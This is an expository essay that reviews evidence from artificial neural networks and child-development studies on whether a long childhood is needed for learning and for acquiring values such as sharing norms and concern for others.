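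*Evidence for the Adaptive Learning Function of Work and Work-Themed Play* proposes that if children play more at their society's complex tasks than at its simple ones, this would support the idea that selection favored childhood as a time to learn. Such a pattern would suggest that play is for learning, but not necessarily that childhood lengthened for learning, because selection could have shaped play to make good use of a childhood that was already long.

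For the argument about emulations, the two histories differ mainly in how much of childhood could be skipped. If learning determined the length of childhood, each year should add something to adult ability, although the last few might add very little. If lifespan determined it, childhood could be several years longer than learning requires, and a person or an emulation might skip the extra years without losing any ability but would still need the rest.

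## Whether a slow start improves a learner

A long childhood might help people learn, whatever first made it long. If the benefit came from how learning works, even a mind without a body would miss out by skipping childhood. Researchers can test this with artificial neural networks, which learn from examples but have no pelvis, metabolism or slow-maturing cells.

Childhood combines years of experience, a brain with more plasticity (the capacity to change with experience) than an adult's, and abilities that develop in a certain order. Children can see before they can walk, for example, and their memory span grows as they learn to talk. An engineer could separate these three features in an emulation, such as by giving twenty years of experience to a learner whose memory and plasticity never changed.

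### A year of watching and listening

Infants see and hear a great deal before they can do much. Cusack, Ranzato and Charvet (2024), in *Helpless infants are learning a foundation model*, estimate that a baby sees a new object every ten seconds for ten hours a day, or about 1.3 million a year, and hears a million words a month. They compare the helpless period to how engineers build foundation models. These large networks first learn from huge amounts of unlabeled text or images, often by predicting parts the engineers have hidden. They then need comparatively little training to take on a new task.

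On this proposal, an infant's brain similarly spends its first months finding patterns in what it sees, hears and feels. The baby seems to be learning very little because it does not yet use these patterns to name things or choose actions. Walking and talking can later build on the patterns and develop quickly. Helplessness would then reflect a stage of learning rather than an unfinished brain. Cusack and colleagues support this with brain scans showing that, at birth, many networks of connected regions already resemble an adult's.

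They also cite experiments with simulated bodies. A network that learns to walk by trial and error has to start from scratch to learn another movement, whereas one that first learns only by watching adapts easily to many tasks. Larger networks gain more from this preparation because they can fit a small set of examples in many ways, most of which fail on new examples. A large brain might therefore need longer preparation.

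These experiments show that watching first is useful, but not that a learner must be unable to act while it watches. A baby that could walk at birth would still see and hear as much. Helplessness improves learning only if acting early would interfere with learning the general patterns, and nobody has shown this in infants. Cusack and colleagues leave open how much of the helplessness comes from the difficulty of controlling a two-legged body.

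The proposal makes several predictions that brain scans could test:

- After the helpless period, the brain should recruit further regions, such as parts of the temporal lobes for sorting things into categories and the frontal lobes for choosing actions.
- Activity in an infant's brain should at first resemble that of networks trained on unlabeled material, and later that of networks trained on labels.
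- Knowledge of objects and places should develop at least as fast as knowledge of people. This separates the proposal from theories in which infants are helpless mainly so that they can learn from others.
- Species with a longer helpless period should form visual patterns that support skills other species lack.

Cusack and colleagues themselves raise an objection to the last prediction. Macaques are helpless for a much shorter time than humans, yet the adult visual systems of the two species appear to represent objects in quite similar ways. If a long helpless period mainly served to build a good model of the visual world, macaques should have a worse model than humans. Any differences may lie in features that only human visual skills need, but nobody has identified such features yet. There is also some evidence against the first prediction, because one of the scanning studies that Cusack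 and colleagues cite found that the prefrontal cortex was already involved in visual attention early in the first year.

Newborn chicks are also hard to reconcile with the idea that a slow start improves a learner. They can walk on the day they hatch, and they learn to recognize objects from very little visual experience. Justin Wood of Indiana University describes work from his own laboratory in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge*. His team placed neural networks with no built-in knowledge of objects in virtual copies of the chambers where real chicks had grown up. By learning to predict what they would see next, the networks acquired the same recognition skills as the chicks. At least for this skill, a learner needs suitable experience but not a helpless period.

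Learning language takes more experience, though perhaps not more than a child gets. In the BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, teams train language models on 100 million words or fewer. A child who hears a million words a month would reach 100 million in a little over eight years. By 2025, models trained on this amount had learned a good deal of English grammar, although by methods very different from a child's. The results suggest that several years of ordinary speech contain enough information to learn grammar from, but they don't show how many of those years a child needs.

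### Starting with less

People who learn a language late usually end up less proficient than those who learned it as small children, even though adults have better memories. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed that the better memory is the problem, a hypothesis known as "less is more" that Elman recounts in *Learning and development in neural networks* (1993). A learner has to work out which parts of words carry which parts of the meaning, such as "-ed" for the past. If any combination of sounds could carry any combination of meanings, three sounds and three meanings would allow 49 pairings, while six of each would allow 3,969. A child who retains only a few pieces at a time has far fewer possibilities to sort through.

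Newport's evidence came from the kinds of mistakes learners make. Late learners tend to use whole memorized forms in the wrong places, as if they had never broken them into parts. Young native learners more often leave parts out, which fits the idea that they learn part by part.

Jeffrey Elman found a similar effect in a small artificial network. The network read sentences one word at a time and had to predict the next word. The sentences came from an invented language with a few English words, in which verbs had to agree with their subjects across clauses, as in "boys who chase dogs see girls". Its memory consisted of a copy of its own previous state, which it received along with each new word. When Elman trained it on the whole language from the start, it failed. He then tried two ways of starting small:

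1. He kept the memory intact but began with 10,000 simple sentences. He raised the share of complex ones by a quarter at each of four further stages, until all of them were complex.
2. He used the whole language throughout but wiped the network's memory after every three or four words. He lengthened the interval over the next three stages and stopped wiping the memory in the last.

Both methods worked. The second is more like childhood, because children hear complex sentences while their memory is still growing. The short memory acted as a filter, so the network could process only short sentences and fragments at first. From these it learned to distinguish nouns from verbs and singular from plural, which helped it handle longer sentences later. However, the first stage took longer, with 12 passes through the sentences instead of five.

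Elman knew that starting small can also do harm. Suppose a network has to output "yes" when exactly one of two switches is on. If training omits the case where both are on until late, the network usually learns to output "yes" when at least one is on, and then cannot correct itself. A restricted start helps only if the early examples follow the same basic rules as the later ones.

Elman saw no reason to reject the pelvic explanation of infancy and offered his result as an additional reason why a long period of development might be adaptive.

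Later experiments did not confirm the result. Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, trained 240 networks of the same design on six versions of a similar language. In five versions, meaning restricted which words could go together. For example, people could walk dogs but not cats. Half of the networks started with simple sentences, and the other half were trained on the full mixture from the start. Starting simple did not improve results in any version and made them worse overall. It was a greater handicap when the words in a clause also gave clues about the noun it described, as they do in English.

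Elman's networks began with connection strengths within 0.001 of zero, while Rohde and Plaut's began with strengths between -1 and 1. Connections as weak as Elman's pass on almost no signal at first, which may be why his networks failed when trained on the whole language. Rohde and Plaut's follow-up, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), found that limiting the memory was also unnecessary, and that both kinds of restriction began to hinder learning as the language grew more like English.

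Rohde and Plaut think that networks of this kind learn simple patterns before complex ones on their own, so nobody has to hide the complex ones. Similarly, many teams in the first BabyLM Challenge, which used child-sized amounts of text, sorted their material from easy to hard and mostly saw little or no improvement. A staged order can help a learner succeed when it would otherwise fail, but so far the networks that learn language well have not needed one.

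### Exploring before settling

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik thinks that children search more widely than adults. A learner has to divide their time between exploring, which means trying things that may turn out to be useless, and exploiting what they already know. Adults have to feed themselves and their families, so they can't spend all their time exploring. Children can, because adults feed and protect them.

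Gopnik compares development to simulated annealing, a method that computers use to search for the best solution to a problem. Always taking the best available step can leave the search stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbors but worse than one further away. Simulated annealing therefore sometimes accepts a worse solution, with a probability that depends on a "temperature":

- chance of accepting a worse solution = e^(−loss ÷ temperature)

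At a temperature of 1, a step that makes things worse by 1 has a 37% chance of being accepted. At 0.2, the chance is 0.7%. The temperature starts high and falls slowly, so the search covers a wide range at first and then settles.

Gopnik and her colleagues tested the idea with a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it. Preschoolers and university students first saw evidence that the machine needed two particular blocks together, then saw new blocks whose effects were ambiguous. The children were more likely to apply the two-block rule, while the adults tended to assume that a single block was responsible. In a later study of unusual causes, preschoolers did better than older children, who did better than adolescents and adults. When the causes were social, however, adolescents were among the most flexible, so flexibility does not simply decline with age.

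The adults also had more experience than the children, and most devices they had used probably needed only one switch. Their answers may reflect strong expectations rather than a less flexible brain. An adult with no experience of machines might be just as open-minded as a child, but no ordinary experiment can include such a person. Even if the comparison with annealing is right, the benefit comes from exploring widely before settling. A learner with mature abilities could do the same if someone else kept it safe while it explored.

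### How learning can make a learner rigid

A network can become harder to change even if nobody programs it to. Elman explained how this happens in networks like his. Each unit adds up its inputs and turns the total into an output between 0 and 1. Training then adjusts each connection as follows:

- change in connection = learning rate × error × slope × activity of the sending unit

The slope measures how much the receiving unit's output changes with a small change in its input. For the function Elman used, it equals output × (1 − output). An untrained unit has an output near 0.5, so its slope is about 0.25. After training, its output may be 0.99 and its slope about 0.01, so the same error changes the connection only a twenty-fifth as much. The network therefore becomes harder to retrain as it learns, whether what it has learned is right or wrong.

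Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) showed in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* that early experience can have permanent effects on much larger networks. They trained a network to recognize objects in small photographs, first blurred to imitate cataracts in infancy and then sharp for 160 passes. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the network never fully recovered, and in the worst cases it made three times as many errors as one that had seen only sharp photographs. In a second experiment, they blurred the photographs for only 40 passes, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most damage when it began about 30 passes into training, and little or none when it began much later.

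Some abnormal starts did no lasting harm. Networks first trained on upside-down photographs or wrong labels recovered quickly. Pure noise did less damage than blur, perhaps because the network learned nothing from noise but learned from blur that pictures have no fine detail. The effect also appeared when the researchers kept the learning rate constant, so it did not depend on reducing the rate over time.

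The reason may be competition within the network. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, studied networks so simple that they could write down equations for the learning. Two pathways, like two eyes, received the same input and shared the job of producing the output. In the simplest case, where every layer of a pathway has the same strength, the equations reduce to:

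- growth in strength ∝ strength^(number of layers − 1) × remaining error

A pathway that is twice as strong as the other therefore grows twice as fast if each has two layers, but 16 times as fast if each has five. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked one pathway for the first 15 passes, the other learned most of what there was to learn, leaving little error for the blocked pathway to correct once it opened. The same block from pass 100 to pass 115 made almost no difference, because both pathways had already learned their share.

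In another simulation they also removed the open pathway's ability to learn one feature. Once the blocked pathway opened, it learned only that feature. It could still change, but nothing drove it to learn the features the open pathway already handled. This matches an older experiment on kittens, in which an eye kept closed by researchers still learned to use the part of the visual field where the open eye was damaged.

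These results show that early experience can matter more than later experience even in an artificial learner, but not that losing plasticity improves learning. Achille and colleagues found that their networks kept improving slightly while becoming more rigid, as they discarded details that didn't help them recognize objects. This suggests that rigidity may come with learning a task well, and that imposing it on a learner would not help.

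### Second languages in artificial learners

If learning always made a learner rigid, language models should have trouble learning a second language after mastering a first. Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested this with two kinds of model, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, training each on 600 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per language, six times over. They paired English with German or Finnish, and English came first in some experiments and second in others. The next table shows how the order of training affected both languages.

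| Order of training | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|
| Both languages from the start | Slightly worse than when it came second | Learned about as well as the second |
| First language, then only the second | Good | Almost entirely forgotten |
| First language, then both | Better or worse, depending on the model | Kept |
| First language, then only the second, with reduced plasticity | Much worse | Partly kept |

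People usually learn a second language better if they start early, and they rarely forget their first language if they stop hearing it as adults. The models, by contrast, learned the second language no worse when they started it late, and they forgot the first. Training them eight times as long on each language did not help them retain it.

The last row shows what happened when Constantinescu and colleagues reduced plasticity on purpose. After the first language, they changed what training tried to minimize:

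- total = error on the second language + λ × penalty for changing connections that matter for the first

A larger λ makes the model more rigid. As λ increased, the model kept more of its first language and learned the second less well, which are the two effects seen in people. When λ was large enough to preserve the first language fully, the model learned almost none of the second. The researchers chose the λ at which the two languages ended up about equal, so the experiment shows that a loss of plasticity can produce both effects, but not that it produces them to the same degree as in people.

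Models that learn from sound gave similar results. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained models on recordings of parents talking to children aged one to five. They used up to 106.5 hours per language, roughly what a child hears in a month, assuming a million words a month at 150 words a minute. They tested whether the models could tell apart similar English syllables such as "dig" and "dog". Models that began English later, after more training on Japanese or French, mostly did as well or better. When English was the first language, longer training on it did not protect it from being forgotten, and the models trained on it longest tended to forget the most.

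The late starters, however, had more training in total. All the models had 120,000 training steps on the second language, but the earliest starter had only 5,000 on the first, while the latest had 120,000. The improvement may therefore come from more experience of speech in general. Constantinescu and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the amount of each language the same in their main comparison. Koga and colleagues tested only the perception of sounds, not grammar.

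Training on blurred pictures harms a network permanently, but learning a first language does not impair its learning of a second. One possible explanation is that blur removes information the network will need, whereas one language contains much that is useful for another. Network size may also matter. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that the early networks became rigid because they were tiny, and that modern models have enough spare capacity to avoid this.

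### From networks to brains

The language models are a counterexample to the claim that successful learning always closes off later learning, but a network cannot show which learning methods a brain uses. The models are only weak evidence that human biology closes off later learning, because a brain differs from them in many other ways. For instance, a child learns to talk in order to get things done with other people, while a language model only predicts text.

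The need for experience is the finding that best applies to people as well as networks, because every network described here had to learn from examples, whatever its design. But the number of words or pictures a network needs is a poor guide to how many years a person needs. Cusack and colleagues estimate that infants need tens of thousands of times less data than large foundation models.

Evidence from artificial networks for a staged order of learning carries over poorly to brains, because the result depends on the initial strength of a network's connections and a brain starts out with a great deal of structure. Experience in the right order could still matter for particular skills. Newborns see only a blurred world, and Cusack and colleagues mention a proposal that the blur helps them learn the coarse features of faces. The blur clears within months, and experiments by Achille and colleagues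 suggest that a much longer delay would do harm. Studies of children's vision are needed to find out whether a short delay helps.

In the network models, declining plasticity seems to benefit memory rather than learning. When one model stopped practicing its first language, reduced plasticity preserved some of what it knew but made it learn the second language less well. In some models, continued practice preserved the first language without this drawback. A learner that stayed as plastic as a child would therefore need another way to retain what it learned first, and practice might be enough.

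## What childhood contributes to a person's values

A person's values are what they care about and the norms they accept as binding. None of the artificial learners described above had to learn to care about anyone, so those experiments cannot show whether people need a childhood to acquire values. Studies of children can help, as long as we keep three claims apart:

- People need experience with other people to acquire values.
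- This experience has to come during a sensitive period, when it affects the brain most strongly.
- It has to go on for many years.

It could be that people need company to acquire values but would acquire them quickly at any age. Ordinary childhoods can't settle this, because nearly everyone has company from birth. Unusual childhoods are more informative, but they leave a problem:

- years of experience = current age − age when the experience began

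If two twelve-year-olds began learning something at different ages, the late starter has also had fewer years of experience. If the late starter does worse, the cause could be a missed sensitive period or less practice.

Values are also hard to measure. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* defines them as broad goals that guide people across situations, and the model psychologists use most has ten basic values, such as benevolence, achievement and power. Adults can rate how much these matter to them, but researchers more often watch what small children do, such as whether they share. Nezlek (2024), in *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation*, compared the two kinds of measure in 1,655 university students. Students who preferred to divide points in ways that also benefited others rated benevolence, conformity and concern for people in general higher than the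 rest did, and pleasure, achievement and power lower. Sharing therefore reflects some of a person's values, but it reveals little about honesty, loyalty or faith.

### How children take up norms

Babies start learning from other people long before they can follow a rule. In *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans* (2025), the developmental psychologist Christian Kliesch argues that this is because they are helpless. When a baby reaches for a toy and can't get it, someone hands it over, so the baby learns that other people are its best means of getting things done. It starts to follow where they look and what their hands do, and by the time it can walk, learning through others has become a habit.

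A young chimpanzee walks at three to five months and can explore objects by itself, so it has less reason to involve its mother. Kliesch notes that a young chimpanzee watches its mother to decide which objects to handle, but rarely looks back at her. Human babies also seem to rely less on others as they become more mobile. At eight months, they tend to remember what they saw with a partner better than conflicting information they saw alone, but by twelve months this bias is gone.

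If Kliesch is right, babies' helplessness is useful whatever first caused it, though he takes no position on what evolution originally selected for. His hypothesis is hard to test because it would be unethical to keep young apes from moving to see whether they become more like human infants. Apes that grew up in human families learned to point and picked up many social skills, but they fell short of human abilities, so human company is not enough without a human brain or, as Kliesch would add, a human baby's slowly developing body. The hypothesis also makes few predictions about what children learn from others. It may explain how babies become good at learning from other people, but it doesn't explain how they come to value one thing over another.

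By about four, children prefer to learn new words from someone who has been right before. Once they trust a person, they copy a great deal, including steps that serve no visible purpose. Such copying is an inefficient way to learn to open a box, but it works well for learning norms, which often have no visible purpose either. Adults also teach children deliberately, which other apes rarely do with their young.

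Children soon start to enforce rules on others. According to *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms*, three-year-olds who have only once seen an adult use an object in a particular way will protest if someone uses it differently. By five, they make up norms for new games and object to violations that would benefit them.

Children only later become willing to give something up to enforce a rule. In *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020) studied 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies and found that children began to punish selfishness toward others in middle childhood, at similar ages in all six.

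Children also learn a rule that requires sacrifice before they start to follow it. In one American study, three- and four-year-olds said that they and others should divide rewards equally, but children did not do so until they were seven or eight. Learning what a norm requires may therefore take much less time than accepting it as binding.

### When children begin to share like the adults around them

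If children acquire norms from their society, children in different societies should start out similar and grow more different with age. House, Silk and colleagues tested this in *Ontogeny of prosocial behavior across diverse societies* (2013) with 326 children aged 3 to 14 and 120 adults. The children came from Los Angeles, a Fijian island, and four groups that live by foraging, herding or small-scale farming: the Aka of the Central African Republic, the Himba of Namibia, the Shuar of Ecuador and the Martu of Australia.

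Each child chose between two trays of food. In one game, the child got one piece either way and could also give one to a partner. In the other, the child could keep two pieces or keep one and give one away. The researchers repeated both games with nobody in the partner's place, to check that children were giving rather than preferring one tray. The table shows how often people picked the tray with one piece on each side.

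| Game | Children | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| Giving is free, partner present | 60% | 73% |
| Giving is free, no partner | 51% | 43% |
| Giving costs one piece, partner present | 34% | 57% |
| Giving costs one piece, no partner | 22% | 33% |

In all six societies, children became more generous with age when they could give without losing anything, and the societies differed little. When giving required a sacrifice, children in all six became less generous until middle childhood. After that, the societies diverged as older children moved toward the level typical of adults in their own society. Concern for others that requires no sacrifice may therefore develop with little influence from any particular culture, whereas how much people will give up for others depends on where they grow up.

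The samples were small, with only 22 Martu children, and the study compared children of different ages instead of following the same children as they grew. The partners also sat face to face, so some children may have shared because they hoped to get something back. House and colleagues warn that choices in the game may not predict how people behave in daily life, where all six groups cooperate a great deal.

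*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) connected these choices to norms more directly, in a larger study of 833 children aged 4 to 17 and 255 adults from eight societies. The study used only the costly game and made the recipients anonymous. About 54% of American adults shared, compared with 20% of Shuar adults and 20% of Hadza adults. In seven of the societies, the researchers also asked adults whether sharing or keeping was the more correct choice. People were more likely to share if they thought sharing was correct, and also if more people in their society thought so.

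Children's choices began to resemble those of local adults at about age eight, and did so reliably from about ten. The early fall in generosity seen in the first study did not reappear, perhaps because the children did not face their partners this time.

In six of the societies, some children first watched a short video in which a local adult said that sharing was right and keeping was wrong, or the reverse. Others heard in a neutral video that both were fine. Compared with the neutral video, hearing that sharing was right multiplied the odds of sharing by about 4.3 on average, and hearing that it was wrong multiplied them by about 0.36. A child with a 30% chance of sharing after the neutral video would therefore have a 65% chance after hearing that sharing was right and a 13% chance after hearing that it was wrong.

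In most places, the videos reliably influenced children starting between the ages of six and eight, but in Berlin and Phoenix they did so by age four. House and colleagues suggest that the youngest children there may have done what they thought an adult wanted. This is a general problem for such experiments, because a child can obey someone in a video for one choice without holding the value behind it. But the results show that a child can learn a new norm in a minute or two and give something up to follow it. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) likewise finds that children adjust how much they share after brief exposure to a new group.

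### Children who grew up in institutions

Researchers cannot deprive children of company to see how it affects their values, but in Romania many children were already growing up in institutions with few caregivers, and researchers could randomly choose some of them to leave. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project began in 2001 with 136 children from six institutions, aged 6 to 31 months, with an average age of 22 months. As *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes, the researchers drew names from a hat to decide who would go to trained foster families and who would stay. They also followed 72 children who had always lived with their own families. The most recent follow-up was at age 16.

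The outcome closest to values is caregivers' ratings, at age 12, of the children's callous and unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt and little concern for other people's feelings. *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality* reports that average scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. But children assigned to stay in the institutions were 7.2 times more likely to score above the cutoff for a high level of these traits.

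Both results could be right if a lack of family care has a severe effect on a few children and little effect on most. But with fewer than about 70 children in each group, a few high scores could produce a ratio like this, and the result depends on where researchers put the cutoff. The effect was stronger for boys. Among them, it seemed to depend more on how well caregivers had responded to a child's distress at age three and a half than on how warm the caregivers were.

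Many of the children who initially stayed in the institutions later left. By age 12, the institutionalized children had spent between 4% and 100% of their lives there, according to *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression*. These departures probably reduced the difference between the groups.

Because of the random assignment, the trial is the best evidence that the care children receive affects how much they come to care about others. It is less informative about timing, because children who moved to a foster family at 12 months instead of 30 also spent longer in family care, and the age at which they moved was not randomly assigned. The institutions also provided some company, so the trial compares good care with poor care rather than with no care. Callous traits are also only part of a person's values, since a child who cares about others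 can still have learned unusual norms, and a callous child may know the usual norms well.

*Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* reports that the foster care group was less irritable at 16. This finding is even less closely related to values, because irritability is part of temperament.

A different trial tested an intervention at a later age. Foster children aged nearly 15 on average received six weeks of group training in compassion, which had no significant effect on callous traits. The two trials can't be compared by age alone, because six weeks of classes is much less than years in a family, so this result doesn't show that the teens are too late.

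### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Some people grow up in good homes but with damage to the prefrontal cortex, which is important for social emotions as well as self-control. Neurologists examined two such patients in their early twenties. A vehicle had run over one of them when she was 15 months old. The other had had a brain tumor removed at three months. Both seemed to recover well, and their intelligence was normal. But as they grew up they stole, lied and sometimes attacked people, and they showed no guilt. Their parents were educated and attentive, and their siblings had no such problems.

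When the neurologists gave them moral dilemmas to discuss, both patients reasoned mainly about how to avoid punishment, which is more typical of a ten-year-old. People who suffer similar damage as adults also make poor decisions and behave badly in company, but they rarely steal or become violent, and they can still explain what the moral rules are.

Later work has found the same pattern, which makes it less likely that the two cases were a coincidence. *Arrested development* (Taber-Thomas, Asp and colleagues, 2014) reports that people with childhood damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the region, approved of more self-serving acts that broke moral rules or hurt others than healthy people did. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* describes one patient who thought it fine to lie on a résumé or harm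 an annoying boss. People whose damage occurred in adulthood rejected such acts as often as healthy people did.

*The Psychosocial Impact of Neurobehavioral Disability* cites further studies in which earlier brain damage led to milder problems with thinking but worse problems with social and moral reasoning. The second finding is surprising because young brains usually recover better. For example, children who lose much of the left half of the brain in infancy often learn to speak fairly well.

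Brain damage in adulthood can still affect moral judgment. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, tested six patients with ventromedial damage and found them more willing than others to approve of harming one person to save several. *The origins of evil* collected 17 published cases in which a brain lesion preceded antisocial behavior such as theft or assault. Those patients were 24 on average when the damage occurred, but their ages varied widely. Doctors had found these cases striking enough to publish, so the collection doesn't show how often adult brain damage leads to antisocial behavior.

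The evidence from lesions doesn't quite show that morality has a sensitive period, though it is often taken to. Patients with early damage lacked a working ventromedial cortex at every later age too, so they show only that a person needs this region to acquire moral concern. Patients with adult damage show that much of this concern survives without the region once acquired. Neither group shows whether someone with an intact brain could first acquire moral concern at thirty. Testing that would require people with intact brains who had the relevant experience late.

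The early cases also show that exposure to norms is not enough by itself, since these patients had as much of it as their siblings but could not use it. Measures of moral reasoning and approval of selfish acts are closer to values than most outcomes in this field, although they still rely on answers to hypothetical questions.

### Late access to language

Most deaf children have hearing parents who do not know a sign language, so some of them have little usable language for years. Their families still care for them, which lets researchers study the effect of language separately from the effect of care.

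Researchers usually use false-belief tasks to test what deaf children who learn language late understand about other people's minds. In a typical task, a girl puts a toy in a basket and leaves, someone else moves it to a box, and the child has to say where the girl will look for it. Most hearing children answer correctly by about five. Deaf children who learn language late are often years behind, and *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* points out that this is true even on versions that need hardly any words.

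Watching people apparently cannot replace talking with them. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a sign language and used gestures they had invented at home. These adults had observed other people all their lives without learning to understand false beliefs.

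*Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, a brain-scanning study of 33 signing children aged 4 to 12, comes close to separating the effect of when experience begins from the effect of how long it lasts. Twelve of the children were first exposed to American Sign Language late, by up to seven years. In most people, a region toward the back of the right side of the brain responds specifically to stories about what others think. In the late starters, it responded as it does in younger children who have had language for about as long, rather than as in children their own age who had signed from birth. Years of experience seemed to matter more than age, which suggests that these children were delayed rather than permanently impaired. The result is tentative because only 12 children were late starters.

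Studies of older people disagree about whether late starters catch up. *The Interplay Between Theory of Mind and Social Emotional Functioning in Adolescents* cites one in which deaf teenagers were still improving at false-belief tasks between 13 and 16, and another in which late signers aged 15 to 28 remained behind hearing people in understanding others. But *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study in which deaf young adults scored the same regardless of when they had learned to sign, though its written format may have distorted the results.

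The most telling case also comes from Nicaragua, where deaf children at new boarding schools began inventing a sign language in the late 1970s. Its first users had few signs for thinking and knowing, and the psychologists Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found that they did poorly on false-belief tasks as adults. Two years later, after learning such signs from younger people, they did much better. So at least this part of understanding others can develop after childhood.

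A person who doesn't understand minds will find it hard to consider someone's wishes or to see a lie as wrong. This understanding is not itself a value, since a skilled swindler also understands minds well.

### Moving to another culture

Migration changes the norms around a person without depriving them of care or language. If there were a sensitive period for acquiring values, people who migrated as children would adopt the new country's values more fully than people who migrated as adults, even after the same number of years there.

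The psychologist Benjamin Cheung and his colleagues tested something close to this in 2011 with people who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver. These immigrants identified more with Canadian culture the longer they had lived there, but only if they had arrived young. Their identification with Chinese culture did not depend on age at arrival or years in Canada. Because the researchers considered both factors, their study is better evidence for a sensitive period than most.

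Still, someone can identify with a culture without sharing its values, such as a person who feels Chinese but holds views common in Canada. Children who migrate also attend local schools, make local friends and learn the language easily, whereas many adults work and live mainly among people from their own country. Adults may change less because their daily lives demand less change, even if their brains are just as plastic. *The Convergence Between Cultural Psychology and Developmental Science* stresses that how migrants adapt depends on their family, their neighborhood, the political climate and how welcome they are. To isolate the effect of age, researchers would have to find adults as immersed in the new culture as schoolchildren are.

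### Twin studies and the family

Twin studies provide the best-known evidence that upbringing matters less than people think. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary, but both kinds usually grow up in one home. By comparing how similar the two kinds of twins are, researchers can divide the differences between people into three parts:

- genes = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins)
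- shared surroundings = 2 × correlation in fraternal twins − correlation in identical twins
- everything else = 1 − correlation in identical twins

Suppose scores for benevolence correlate at 0.4 in identical twins and 0.2 in fraternal twins. Genes then account for 40% of the variation and shared surroundings for none of it. The other 60% comes from experiences that differ between twins and from measurement error. If the fraternal correlation were 0.3, genes and shared surroundings would account for 20% each.

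Most studies of adult values find little or no effect of the shared home. Religion is a partial exception, since families clearly influence how religious teenagers are, though this influence fades once they leave home. Genes may affect values partly through temperament. In *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016) note that values and personality share some of their genetic variation. They found that people's genetic scores for neuroticism, a tendency toward worry and low mood, were related to their values.

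These formulas divide up the differences between the people in the study, so they leave out any influence that everyone receives. They therefore do not show that parents, or childhood as a whole, contribute almost nothing. In a town where all families speak Spanish, the shared home would account for none of the variation in which language people speak, although no child would speak Spanish without hearing it. The same applies to a norm that nearly all families in a country teach. Twin studies compare homes within one culture, most of them adequate, so they cannot show what would happen to a child with no culture at all.

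The reply does not support the belief that ordinary differences between parents, such as how strict they are, have a lasting effect on values, and the twin evidence counts strongly against that belief. The reply also needs independent support, because by itself it shows only that a large effect of culture could be hidden. The Bucharest trial provides some, since it included conditions far worse than those in an ordinary family and found an effect. The sharing studies provide more. Genetic differences between populations could in principle explain why Americans share more often than the Shuar in the same game, but not why a video changed what children did.

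### Values that change in adulthood

Adults can change their minds about moral questions. In American opinion polls, support for same-sex marriage rose from about a quarter of adults in the mid-1990s to about 70% in the early 2020s. The rise was too fast to come only from younger people replacing older ones, so many adults must have changed their view. Some may have changed a value, while others may have applied values they already held, such as fairness or commitment, to people they had not thought about before.

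Surveys of the same adults several years apart show that their basic values are fairly stable but not fixed. Well before adulthood, people already become less influenced by how much others give. In *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, participants divided ten points between themselves and a stranger, then saw how someone else had divided theirs. The older the adolescents were, the less this example changed what they gave.

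However, all of these adults had been through childhood, and they already cared about some people, understood rules and knew what it was to be treated unfairly. Revising existing values may be much easier than acquiring values for the first time. Language is similar, in that adults can learn a second language far better than people who reach adulthood without any language can learn a first. So although adult change is good evidence that particular values are not fixed in childhood, it is weak evidence that childhood is unnecessary for acquiring values.

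### Whether the experience must come early and last long

The claim that children need social experience to learn norms is well supported, because norms differ between societies and a child can only learn the local ones from other people. The evidence that children need social experience to care about others at all is good but less complete. The Bucharest trial measured concern for others only roughly, and very young children are similar across societies, which suggests that some concern for others develops wherever a child has ordinary care.

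Sensitive periods exist in humans, but the clearest ones concern the senses. Babies born with cataracts are worse at recognizing faces later in life if doctors don't treat the cataracts within about four months, according to *Postnatal dependency as the foundation of social learning in humans*. Early blur had a similar effect on some of the artificial networks described earlier. Values draw on many abilities, and a sensitive period for one of them need not limit the others.

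The evidence that values have a sensitive period is suggestive at best, and some of it points to middle childhood rather than infancy. House and colleagues cite research on children who lived through civil war. Those who experienced it between the ages of 7 and 12 later made markedly more equal choices in sharing games, while those who experienced it between 3 and 6 did not. The effect seemed to last into adulthood. It may not reflect a sensitive period, since war does not affect families at random and older children understand and remember more of it. But the ages match when children begin to follow their own society's norms even if doing so means giving something up. If this is a sensitive period, it begins years after birth, so being born early or late would hardly affect it.

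The claim that acquiring values requires many years has the weakest support, although nearly everyone does spend many years acquiring them. Children pick up a single norm from one demonstration, yet they take eight to ten years to share like adults. They probably spend some of that time learning from thousands of occasions when someone was kind, unfair or angry. They may also need time to develop self-control, which depends on practice and on the slow maturing of the prefrontal cortex. A child who keeps both sweets despite knowing that sharing is right may not need more lessons in fairness.

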